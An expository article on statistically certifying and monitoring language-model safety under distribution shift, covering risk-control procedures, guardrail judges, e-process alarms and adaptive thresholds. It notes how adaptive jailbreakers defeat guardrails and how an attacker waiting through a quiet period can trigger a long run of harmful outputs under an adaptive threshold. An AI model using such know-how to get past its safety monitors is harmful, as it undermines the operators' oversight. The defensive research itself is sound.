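# Adaptive and Online Certification of Language Model Safety

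## What a fixed-distribution safety certificate promises

Language models sometimes give harmful or wrong answers. Developers make these less common by training the model and by adding guardrails, which are separate classifiers that block some prompts and answers. Neither method measures how often the finished system still fails. A safety certificate gives an upper bound α on the system's risk, based on a procedure with stated assumptions and a stated probability of error.

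The loss scores each output from 0 to 1, with 1 for a harmful or wrong answer. The risk is the expected loss over the prompts the system will receive and the answers it will give. Before looking at any data, the operator picks a target risk α and an error probability δ, which is the chance that the procedure certifies a system whose risk is above α.

Most of these certificates rest on fixed-distribution risk control. The operator chooses the system's settings on a labelled calibration sample, and the bound then holds for future data from the same distribution. The distribution can have any shape, but it must stay the same. It rarely does in deployment, since users find new uses, attackers find new attacks and developers replace the model. Adaptive and online certification is the attempt to keep or renew the bound as the distribution changes.

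### How an operator computes the bound

Suppose a chat system has a filter that gives every draft answer a safety score. The system releases the answer if the score reaches a threshold λ and withholds it otherwise. The loss is 1 if the system releases a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so raising λ never increases the loss.

Later work builds on the procedure in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). It was written for classifiers that output a set of possible labels, where a larger set is more cautious. Here, a stricter release threshold corresponds to a larger set.

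1. The operator draws n prompts independently from the distribution that the system will face, runs the system on them and labels the answers.
2. For each candidate threshold, the operator averages the losses. This average is the empirical risk.
3. A margin for sampling error turns the average into an upper confidence bound, a number that lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. The operator deploys the smallest λ for which the bound is below α both there and at every stricter threshold.

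With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the risk at the deployed threshold is at most α. Searching over many thresholds requires no further correction, because the risk falls steadily as λ rises. The procedure can choose a threshold with risk above α only if the bound is below the true risk at the threshold where that risk equals α exactly, and this happens with probability at most δ.

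The size of the margin depends on the inequality used in step 3. The simplest, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the empirical risk, regardless of its value. Bates and colleagues present Hoeffding's bound only as an illustration. They recommend the exact binomial bound for losses of 0 or 1, and a bound that tightens when the losses vary little for graded losses.

### A worked example: 299 clean prompts

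Suppose the operator wants to certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence (α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05) for one system at one fixed threshold, and all n calibration answers are harmless. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of n harmless answers would be 0.99ⁿ. The operator can certify once this probability is no more than 0.05. The smallest n that meets this condition is 299, which gives a probability of 0.0495.

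The number of clean prompts n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α), which at 95% confidence is close to 3/α. A target of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean prompts. For the 1% target, a single failure in the sample raises the required number of prompts from 299 to 473. Hoeffding's simple margin would require 14,979 clean prompts for the same 1% target, so the choice of inequality matters greatly when failures are rare.

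The 299 prompts have to be independent draws. Ten rewordings each of thirty requests provide much less information than 300 independent prompts. The calculation is also valid only if the operator fixed n in advance and checked the results once. An operator who checks after every prompt and stops when the results look good needs a different kind of test. The 1% limit is an average over traffic, so a service that answers a million prompts a day could produce 10,000 harmful answers daily without breaching its certificate.

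### Settings without a natural order, and selective risk

The procedure above needs a loss that falls as the threshold rises. Many quantities of interest lack this property, including selective risk, which is central to systems that may decline to answer. Selective risk averages the loss over only the answers that the system releases, whereas marginal risk averages it over all inputs and counts a withheld answer as harmless. If a system receives 10,000 prompts and releases 1,000 answers, 50 of which are harmful, its marginal risk is 0.5% and its selective risk is 5%. Raising the threshold can increase selective risk, because the filter may remove a larger share of the good answers than of the bad ones.

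*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for order by testing, for each setting λ, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. From the calibration data the operator computes a p-value, which is small when such good results would be unlikely under that hypothesis. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting. Because each test could wrongly certify a setting, the procedure caps the probability of any false certification at δ. The Bonferroni correction does this by testing each of N settings at level δ/N. With twenty settings, the 299 clean prompts of the example become 597. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need this stricter level. The operator orders the settings in advance from most to least likely to be safe, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that can't be certified. The order must not depend on the calibration data.

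The result is a set of certified settings. The guarantee holds for whichever setting the operator picks, even if the operator chooses by comparing their usefulness on the same data. For selective risk, only released answers count towards the sample, so a system that withholds nine answers in ten needs roughly 2,990 prompts to collect 299 released answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that a system can satisfy a certificate on risk alone by declining nearly every query. They therefore also require the system to answer a minimum share of queries, and their procedure issues no certificate when it cannot certify any setting for both that minimum and the target risk.

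### A guarantee in expectation

A weaker promise needs fewer prompts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × empirical risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most α. This expectation runs over the calibration sample and the next prompt together.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. This holds for independent draws from one distribution but not for a stream whose failure rate drifts upwards. If the operator could see the next prompt's loss along with the n calibration losses, they could choose the threshold at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. Under exchangeability, the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is that average. Because the operator cannot see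 the next loss, they substitute the worst possible value, 1, which can only make the threshold stricter.

With no failures, the rule certifies 1% from 99 prompts, a third of the earlier number, but the operator gives up assurance about the particular threshold chosen. Suppose the unfiltered system fails more than 1% of the time and the filter's scores have no ties. The laxest threshold with no failures among 99 prompts then has a true risk above 1% in 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, of calibration draws, and lower risks in the other draws keep the average within 1%. In a tumour-segmentation experiment in the same paper, with a target of 0.1, the risk averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Many splits must therefore have exceeded the target, though part of the scatter comes from the finite test sets. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues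 (2026) calibrated alarm thresholds for language models both ways. They favour the high-probability version where one violation is serious and calibration data are plentiful.

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never increase as λ increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases that violate this condition and in which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, which is valid but overly conservative unless the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which extends the method from average loss to the average of the worst losses, lists the same two conditions, monotone and exchangeable losses, as its main limitations.

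### C-SafeGen: a certificate for generated text

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this machinery to language model output. Its decoder pauses at the end of each claim, roughly a sentence, and submits the text so far to a guardrail model. If the guardrail's score for "safe" does not beat its highest score for an unsafe category by a set margin, the decoder deletes the claim and samples another. If the decoder makes no progress for too long, it perturbs the model's cached internal state to steer the text in a new direction. The margin, the limit on how long the decoder can go without progress, and the rules for detecting the end of a claim make up a configuration.

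*C-SafeGen* offers two certificates. The first gives an upper confidence bound on the risk of one configuration, using the same kind of binomial and Hoeffding inequalities as above. The second starts from a target risk and gives a set of configurations that meet it, as Learn then Test does. The first guarantee covers the average risk over prompts, not the risk of any individual answer, because its proof works with the mean, although the theorem as printed seems to bound the risk of a single output.

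The loss is one minus the guardrail's probability that the answer is safe. The certificate therefore covers the average probability of being unsafe that the guardrail assigns to answers, which reflects human judgement of harm only as far as the guardrail reproduces it. The decoder also resamples claims until the same guardrail accepts them, so a lower loss than rival decoders under that guardrail is partly a result of this selection.

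Kang and colleagues took harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and appended adversarial suffixes optimised against each model. They tested two Llama-3.1 models, listed as having 8 and 13 billion parameters. The measured risks stayed below the certified bounds. At a target of 0.10, every configuration they evaluated stayed under the target, and stricter margins gave lower and steadier risk. The decoder took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with caching, while generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40. The test and calibration prompts came from the same benchmarks, so these results confirm the mathematics only under its own assumptions. In the appendix, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new user queries or attack strategies may compromise safety after deployment, and they call for adaptive or online certification.

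### What has to stay fixed

Two other guardrail papers give the conditions in more detail. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify the error rate of a judge, a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. Their bound assumes that the generating model's weights, its decoding procedure, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same between certification and deployment. They class a change in any of these as distribution shift, and the bound must be recomputed if the change alters the certified distribution. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, certify the rate at which a judge misses attacks, and warn that a shift in the mix of attacks, the user population or the judge model can invalidate the result.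 The verifier, the program or model that supplies the labels, is therefore a fifth item that has to stay the same.

Statisticians distinguish several kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes. In label shift, the frequency of each class changes but the inputs within each class are distributed as before. For a certificate on prompts, where the label records whether the system's answer is harmful, a new population of users may cause covariate shift, and a new model causes concept shift because the same prompt now leads to different answers. Pure label shift does not change a missed-attack rate like that of Jawad and colleagues, because the rate is measured only on attacks and the mix of attacks stays the same.

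Once a bound is voided, the calibration data no longer limit how far risk may have risen. Risk may not have risen at all, but for each of the five items the increase can be large.

**Prompt distribution.** Suppose 1% of the prompts behind the 299-prompt certificate were jailbreaks, attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions. A system with a true failure rate of 1% could then fail on every jailbreak and on nothing else. If jailbreaks grew to 10% of traffic, that system's failure rate would rise to 10% without any change to the system. Adaptive attackers are even harder to certify against, because they choose each prompt after seeing the last answer. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each attack and counted one success as a failure of the guardrail. With guardrail prompts from two ordinary prompt optimisers, the missed-attack rate rose to 0.8, whereas with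 one of their certified prompts it stayed at or below 0.07. They present this as a robustness check outside the guarantee, which covers single queries from the calibration distribution.

**Model.** Changing a model's weights changes its answers, and a newer model is not always safer. With the same unoptimised instructions, the judge in that paper missed 60% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in documents, when it ran on gpt-4o-mini, and 38% when it ran on gpt-5.4-mini. On Deepset, a collection of direct attacks, switching to the newer model raised the miss rate from 29% to 35%. Each new version therefore needs its own certificate, and each certificate adds another chance of error.

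**Decoding settings.** Changing the margin in *C-SafeGen* changes the measured risk even when the model and prompts stay the same, so a certificate for a strict margin does not cover a looser one. An operator who has certified a set of configurations can switch freely among them. Jawad and colleagues restrict their guarantee to a judge that always picks its most probable output, and leave open whether it holds under random sampling.

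The system prompt contains the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and operators edit it often. In the BIPIA test, rewriting the judge's instructions alone cut the missed-attack rate on gpt-4o-mini from 60% to 2%, but it also reduced the share of harmless inputs let through from 90% to 58%. An edit that raised the missed-attack rate as sharply could invalidate an existing certificate.

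**Verifier.** Replacing the verifier changes the loss, and therefore what the certified number means. If the verifier only labels answers, the operator can run the new one over the stored calibration answers and recompute the bound. In *C-SafeGen* the verifier also steers the decoder, so replacing it changes the answers and the operator has to generate them again. Even with the same verifier, the certified rate can understate the true rate. If the verifier recognises only half of all harmful answers, a certified rate of 1% allows a true rate of 2%. On BeaverTails, a dataset of some 300,000 labelled exchanges, Lamb and colleagues' best upper bounds on the judges' own error were between 0.169 and 0.226. The actual error may be lower, but these bounds exceed the 0.10 target that *C-SafeGen* certifies with a similar classifier.

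### Reweighting the old data

If covariate shift is the only change, the operator can correct for it without new labels. Let p(x) be the density of prompts at calibration and q(x) their density now. The operator multiplies the loss of each calibration prompt by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so prompts that have become more common count for more. If each prompt still leads to the same expected loss, the average of w(x) times the loss under the old distribution equals the average loss under the new one, since p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x). Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Shimodaira (2000) and to the weighted conformal prediction of Tibshirani and colleagues (2019).

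In the jailbreak example, a rise from 1% to 10% of traffic gives each calibration jailbreak a weight of 10 and every other prompt a weight of about 0.91. The 299 prompts contain about three jailbreaks, which now represent a tenth of all traffic, so zero failures among the 299 are no longer enough. To certify 1% on the new mix, the operator has to rule out an old-mix failure rate above 0.1%, since all such failures might be jailbreaks, and that takes 2,995 prompts without a failure. Reweighting cannot make up for missing data on a kind of attack that never occurred in the calibration distribution, where p(x) = 0.

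The ratio must also be known or estimable. Unlabelled prompts from the new traffic help, but densities over free text are hard to estimate, and any error in the weights carries over into the bound. Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the ratio, and also promises to answer a minimum share of the new traffic, no procedure can certify reliably across all the shifts this allows, however large the sample. Their workable version assumes that the shift acts through a fixed number of strata chosen beforehand, and estimates one weight for each. In a simulation of 1,024 cases, the method with exact weights certified 583 and the version with estimated weights certified 8, with no violations by either. On a real shift, from questions about encyclopaedia articles to questions about news, the version with estimated weights issued no certificate.

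Reweighting also works only if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so it cannot handle changes to four of the five items above. If the model, decoding settings or system prompt changes, the stored answers come from a system no longer in use. Reweighting the prompts cannot correct for this, so the operator has to generate and label new answers. If the verifier changes, the operator has to at least relabel the stored answers.

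## Why repeated checks need a different kind of test

An operator who labels new answers for another certificate will want to check the results as they come in. But the 299-prompt certificate's 5% error probability holds only if the operator checks the results once, because each further check gives an unsafe system another chance to pass.

Suppose a system's failure rate is just above the 1% limit, and the operator tests a fresh sample every month at the 5% level. The probability that all twelve tests in a year correctly deny certification is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one false certificate is 46%.

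Often the operator instead adds each month's answers to the old ones and retests the whole collection. Successive results share most of their data, so they resemble each other and errors build up more slowly. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives figures for trials that compare two equally good treatments at the 5% level, and notes that other kinds of data behave in broadly the same way. The table compares these figures with the error from separate samples.

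| Number of looks | New sample each time | One accumulating sample (Pocock) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

With 1,000 looks at an accumulating sample the error reaches 53%, and with unlimited looks it reaches 100%. Repeated checks also raise the error of the 1% certificate. An operator who runs the exact binomial test after every prompt can first certify at prompt 299 if there are no failures, then at prompt 473 with one failure, 628 with two and 773 with three. The probability of a false certificate rises from 5.0% at the first of these points to 10.7% by the fourth.

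Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide when to stop sampling. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) trace warnings about it back to the 1940s and quote Anscombe's 1954 phrase, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look. Testing at the 1.06% level at each of ten looks gives an overall error probability of 5%. In his example of a lymphoma trial with five looks, the p-value at the last look was below 5% but not below the required 1.58%, so the difference was not significant. A Bonferroni correction across the looks is also valid, but Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, note that it is usually too strict when the looks share data. Both remedies require the operator to fix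 the number of looks in advance, but checks on a deployed service continue indefinitely.

### Betting against the claim that the system is unsafe

A different kind of test lets the operator check the results any number of times. The operator bets imaginary money against the hypothesis that the system is unsafe, with a risk of at least α at every prompt, and the winnings measure the evidence against that hypothesis.

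1. The operator starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next loss, the operator chooses a bet λ between 0 and 1/(1 − α). The choice may depend on all earlier losses.
3. Once the answer has a label, the operator multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(α − loss).
4. The operator issues a certificate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ.

A harmless answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + λα, a small gain. A harmful one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α), and the upper limit on λ keeps this factor from going below zero.

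If the hypothesis is true, the expected loss on the next prompt, given everything seen so far, is at least α, so the expected value of the factor is at most 1. The wealth therefore doesn't grow on average, whatever the operator bets. A process that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average given the past is called a test supermartingale.

The operator may still have a lucky run, and Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often that happens. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the operator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping can't raise the average, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching 1/δ were greater than δ, the lucky runs alone would contribute more than δ × 1/δ = 1 to that average, which is impossible. With δ = 0.05, the operator certifies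 at a wealth of 20, and the test is anytime-valid because the 5% limit applies to all the checks together, from the first prompt onwards.

Wealth of this kind is one example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data seen so far. Some hypotheses require the broader class of e-processes. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of testing whether a sequence of zeros and ones is exchangeable. A gambler who sees all the data has no useful test supermartingale for this hypothesis, but does have a useful e-process. Its value is the lowest wealth among many simultaneous games, each played against one of the distributions that the hypothesis allows.

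The prompts need not be independent. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a game in which an adversary sees the bet and all past data before choosing the distribution of the next loss. Their guarantee holds if the adversary keeps the expected loss at the hypothesised value, and in the one-sided test used here, a higher expected loss only lowers the wealth. Therefore, if a system is unsafe at every prompt, an attacker who adapts to its earlier answers can't make it pass with probability greater than δ.

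### How much to bet

In the 1% example, the largest allowed bet is 1/0.99. With that bet, each clean prompt (one with a harmless answer) multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, so the wealth passes 20 after 299 clean prompts, the same number the fixed-sample test needs. But a single failure reduces the wealth to zero, and later evidence cannot restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on methods that avoid it.

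If the operator bets half the maximum, each clean prompt multiplies the wealth by about 1.00505, and certification takes 595 clean prompts if none fail. A failure now halves the wealth, and it takes about 138 more clean prompts to recover. With one failure, the operator certifies after 734 prompts, compared with 473 for a test that fixes its sample size in advance. But the operator can check after every prompt and doesn't have to decide beforehand how many failures to tolerate.

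The best bet depends on the true failure rate p. Ramdas and colleagues recommend maximising the average growth of the logarithm of wealth, a criterion from Kelly's 1956 work on gambling. They note that this also minimises the expected time to reach a very high threshold. For losses of 0 or 1, the best bet is a fraction 1 − p/α of the largest bet. Half the largest bet is therefore best for a system that fails 0.5% of the time, and even then certification takes about 1,940 prompts on average. A system that fails 0.1% of the time needs about 690 prompts with the half bet and 445 with the best bet, which is nine tenths of the largest. If the true rate is between 0.72% and 1%, a tester using the half bet loses wealth in the long run and will probably never certify the system, even though it meets its target.

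The operator doesn't know p but can estimate it from the losses so far and use the estimate to adjust each new bet. An estimate of zero failures would again produce the largest bet, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cap the bet at half or three quarters of the maximum.

Another way to hedge is to divide the starting wealth among several fixed bets and add up the results. An operator who splits it equally between the largest bet and the half bet certifies after 352 clean prompts. One failure wipes out the wealth on the largest bet, and certification takes 870 clean prompts, compared with 733 for the half bet alone. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, combine bets in this way to certify how large a margin for error a robot's controller needs. Their worked example uses a target of 10% and a single bet of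 1/2, and wealth passes 20 after 62 clean observations in a row.

### From a test to a confidence sequence

The same game can give a running upper bound on the risk. The operator plays a separate game against each possible value m of the risk, with its own wealth and with m in place of α. At any time, the values for which the wealth has never reached 1/δ are still plausible, and the largest of them is the current upper bound. The bound can fail only if the wealth in the game against the true value reaches 1/δ, which Ville's inequality shows has probability at most δ. The resulting intervals form a confidence sequence, meaning that all of them contain the true risk simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

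With the half bet in every game and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 5.7% after 100 clean prompts, 2.0% after 300 and 0.6% after 1,000. It falls below 1% at prompt 595, the same prompt at which the certification test succeeds, because that test is the game against m = 1%. If prompt 1,001 fails, the newly computed bound rises to 0.73%. Because all the intervals hold simultaneously, the operator may keep quoting the lowest bound so far, 0.6%, but only if the risk has stayed the same throughout.

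Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also obtain a lower bound by splitting the wealth in each game between a bet that the risk is below m and a bet that it is above m. In their simulations, the resulting intervals are much narrower than those from anytime-valid versions of Hoeffding's inequality when the losses vary little. Intervals that stay valid however often the data are checked must be somewhat wider than ordinary ones. The width of an ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while that of a typical confidence sequence shrinks like √(log n/n).

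### Reversing the bet to raise an alarm

A test that certifies safety can serve as an alarm if the operator instead bets that the risk exceeds α. The hypothesis being tested is then that the risk is at most α at every prompt. Each loss multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(loss − α), with λ between 0 and 1/α, so the wealth rises after failures and falls after clean prompts. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) build their monitor on this process in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* and raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

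The two tests control opposite errors. For the certifying test, δ limits the probability of ever certifying a system that is unsafe at every prompt. For the alarm test, it limits the probability of ever raising an alarm about a system that stays within its limit. Neither test limits the probability of failing to certify a safe system or failing to raise an alarm about an unsafe one. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't certify that a system is safe, because the operator may have too little data or may have chosen poor bets.

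If the operator wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from the 1% limit to 5%, the best bet is about 4.04. Each failure then multiplies the wealth by 5, and each clean prompt multiplies it by 0.96. Each factor is the outcome's probability at a 5% failure rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. Two failures among the first seven prompts are enough to raise an alarm. If the failure rate is 5% from the start, the average wait for an alarm is between 73 and 112 prompts.

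Under distribution shift, an alarm is easier to interpret than a certificate. An alarm is evidence against the claim that the risk stayed within α the whole time, so it suggests that the risk exceeded α at some point. Because a certificate is evidence against the claim that the risk was at or above α the whole time, it suggests only that the risk was below α at some point. Timans and colleagues certify risk only for streams whose distribution doesn't change.

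### Old evidence and present risk

Trakas and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own certificates, which describe a past moment. Before relying on one, they add a buffer for any increase in risk since then. An operator who has promised 1% and believes that the risk can rise by at most 0.2 percentage points would have to certify 0.8%, which takes at least 373 clean prompts instead of 299. The limit on the increase is an assumption that the test does not check.

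A confidence sequence has the same weakness. Ramdas and colleagues show that one standard construction remains valid when the risk varies, but it then covers the average risk so far. If a system fails 0.2% of the time over 9,000 prompts and 5% of the time over the next 1,000, its average failure rate is 0.68%, so a correct bound on that average could stay below 1% while 5% of recent answers are harmful.

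A long safe history can also delay an alarm. With the bet of 4.04, 1,000 clean prompts reduce the wealth to about 10⁻¹⁸. Reaching 20 would then take 28 failures in a row, whereas two would have been enough at the start. If the failure rate then rises to 5%, the alarm comes, on average, more than 1,000 prompts after the rise.

An operator could avoid these losses by betting only when the average loss to date exceeds the limit. The wealth then stays at 1 through the safe period, but the average responds slowly. If the loss rate rises to 5% after 1,000 clean prompts, it takes about 250 more prompts for the average to pass the 1% limit and betting to begin. Ville's inequality limits false alarms under both strategies, but it doesn't limit how long detection takes.

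### Restarts and change detectors

The simplest solution is to discard the old evidence periodically and start again with a wealth of 1. But each restart is a new test with its own chance of error, so monthly restarts at δ = 0.05 raise the chance of at least one error in a year to as much as 46%. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) runs one e-process for each release threshold, restarts the evidence every epoch, and gives each later epoch a smaller share of δ so that the shares never add up to more than δ. Even with scheduled restarts, a change late in an epoch can take longer to detect, because the new evidence has to overcome the history since the last restart.

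A change detector closes this gap by starting a new game at every prompt and letting all the games run. Ramdas and colleagues describe the sum of their wealths as the fortune of a gambler who puts in one more dollar each round. If every game uses the same bet, the operator has to store only one number, M, which starts at 0 and changes at each prompt by the rule

new M = (old M + 1) × (1 + λ(loss − α)).

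The operator raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold A. Whenever the risk rises, one of the games started at that moment, so it carries no earlier losses. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this construction for data of any distribution and gives explicit bounds on the average delay. A related procedure, CUSUM, uses the largest of these wealths instead of their sum.

The guarantee against false alarms is weaker than Ville's, because a false alarm may still be certain to happen eventually. While the risk stays within its limit, the money in the games doesn't grow on average, so the expected value of M at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of dollars paid in, which is one per prompt. M is at least A when the alarm is raised, so the average time to a false alarm is at least A prompts. A threshold of 20, which gives a 5% error probability in a single game, would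 guarantee only that a detector averages at least 20 prompts between false alarms.

Suppose instead that the operator labels 1,000 answers a day and accepts one false alarm every 100 days, so that A = 100,000. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the test with the bet of 4.04 raises an alarm within about 320 labelled prompts on average, no matter how long the system was safe before. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 56 prompts to this delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of A.

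The size of the rise matters far more. With the same bet, the wealth in each game tends to shrink if the failure rate rises to only 2%, and the operator may wait a very long time for an alarm. The best bet for a rise to 2% is about 1.01, and even then an alarm can take about 3,100 prompts on average. An operator who doesn't know how large the rise will be can average several detectors with different bets. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, notes that such a mixture keeps the same guarantee on false alarms.

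These delays are all measured in labelled prompts. If the operator labels one answer in a hundred, a delay of 320 labels means the service has answered 32,000 prompts since the rise. At a failure rate of 5%, about 1,600 of those answers were harmful.

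## Adjusting the threshold after each observed error

A change detector can show that risk has risen, but it doesn't adjust the release threshold. Other methods adjust the threshold after every labelled answer, making it stricter after a failure and slightly laxer after a success. These methods don't estimate the current risk or test any hypothesis about it. They guarantee only that the average error over a long stream approaches α, not that it will be close to α over any short period.

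### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method for prediction sets. A prediction set is a range of values that should contain the correct one, such as a forecast interval for tomorrow's share price, and an error is a set that misses. Ordinary conformal prediction makes the set just wide enough to have contained a share 1 − α of the calibration values. If the data drift, that width no longer gives an error rate of α. Gibbs and Candès therefore build each set with a working level αₜ in place of α, and change it after every round:

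αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a fixed step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which widens the next set. A hit raises the level by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss, and the level has no net change only if one set in ten misses.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T rounds the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

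average error − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T.

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, provided that the working level can't run away. Below 0, the rule outputs a set that contains every possible value, so it can't miss and the level rises again. Above 1, it outputs an empty set, which must miss, and the level falls. No single update exceeds γ, so the level always lies between −γ and 1 + γ. The average error therefore differs from α by at most

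(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

The derivation doesn't use probability, so the bound holds even if the data drift, jump or come from an adversary who has seen every earlier set, and even if the underlying predictor is poor. But the update requires knowing after each round whether the set missed. If the operator labels only one prompt in a hundred, T counts the labelled prompts, and the bound applies only to the average error over those prompts. If a verifier supplies the labels, the bound applies to the errors measured by those labels.

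### Rolling risk control

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the rule from hits and misses to any bounded loss, and named the result rolling risk control. For a filter that releases an answer if its safety score reaches λ, the update is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(lossₜ − α).

The threshold update has the opposite sign from the update in adaptive conformal inference, because a higher release threshold is stricter, while a higher working level is less strict. A withheld answer has a loss of 0.

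Keeping the average loss near or below α requires a fixed step size and a setting strict enough to keep the loss below α on every input. A release filter has such a setting, since it can withhold everything. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can never rise above 1 + γ, so by the same cancellation the average loss is at most α + (1 + γ − λ₁)/(γT). Convergence to exactly α also requires a lax setting whose loss always exceeds α. A filter on a mostly safe model has no such setting, so its average loss may end up below α, which does no harm.

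The bound holds even if a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the loss, but unless stricter thresholds generally do so, adjustments between the two extremes would achieve little. Timans and colleagues interpret the rule as an implicit sequential test that uses its evidence to move the threshold instead of raising an alarm.

### How much the average leaves open

With a step size of 0.01, a starting level of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, Gibbs and Candès's bound is 0.91/10, or 9.1 percentage points. The bound falls to one percentage point after 9,100 rounds.

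For a target of 10%, most of this gap is below the target, which is the safe direction. The working level can fall by at most 0.11 from its start, so the average error over the first 1,000 rounds can't exceed 11.1%. It could be as low as 0.9%, because the level may take 900 rounds without an error to climb from 0.1 to 1. The danger comes after a long period with few errors has pushed the level up to 1, because the average error over the next 1,000 rounds can then reach 20%.

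A larger step size tightens the bound. At γ = 0.05 the gap after 1,000 rounds is at most 1.9 points, but the working level moves five times as far after each result as it does at γ = 0.01. Gibbs and Candès warn that the rule can meet its average error target while swinging between sets that are too wide and sets that are too narrow. They used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, where the bound after 1,000 rounds is 18 points. They also argue that no better general bound is available without a good starting level. In a simplified model with one fixed ideal level, the gap depends on how far the rule starts from that level.

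The average error also doesn't depend on when the failures occur. A stream with 100 failures followed by 900 successes has an average error of 10%, the same as a stream that fails at every tenth prompt. The rule can produce the first stream if γ = 0.001 and the level starts at 0.1. The failures lower the level to 0.01, and the successes bring it back to 0.1. With γ = 0.01, the rule would stop the failures after twelve, unless about 800 successes in a row had raised the level beforehand. An attacker who waits through a quiet period can therefore cause a long run of failures.

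Feldman and colleagues measure such runs with a counter that goes up by one at each miss and resets to zero at each hit. If misses are independent and occur 10% of the time, the counter averages 1/9. In the clustered stream above, it averages 5.05. They ran their rule with a 90% coverage target on five series, including road traffic, wind power and electricity prices. The sets reached the target, but the counter averaged more than 1/9, so misses came in clusters. When they used the counter as the loss, with a target of 1/9, they controlled the runs and still met the coverage target.

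Failures can also concentrate in one kind of case. In another experiment, Feldman and colleagues estimated the distance to every pixel in video filmed from a moving car, and required intervals that covered 80% of pixels on average. The intervals covered less than 60% of the centre of the image in 17% of frames. Adding a second rule to limit such frames to 10% reduced them to 9.9% and raised overall coverage to about 86%. An operator could likewise run separate rules for jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, as long as each kind has its own labels.

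The rule often does better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. They show four stocks in detail, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive rule's coverage varied no more than would be expected if errors occurred independently 10% of the time. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The theorem doesn't guarantee similar results on other data.

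*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a guarantee on the long-run average as weaker, but still available under arbitrary and unknown shift. A guarantee for each round needs more assumptions. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the risk below α at every round with probability at least 1 − δ, while the system keeps learning from its own data. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds. They assume that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution and that the operator has a fallback policy known to be safe.

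### Risk per input and risk per released answer

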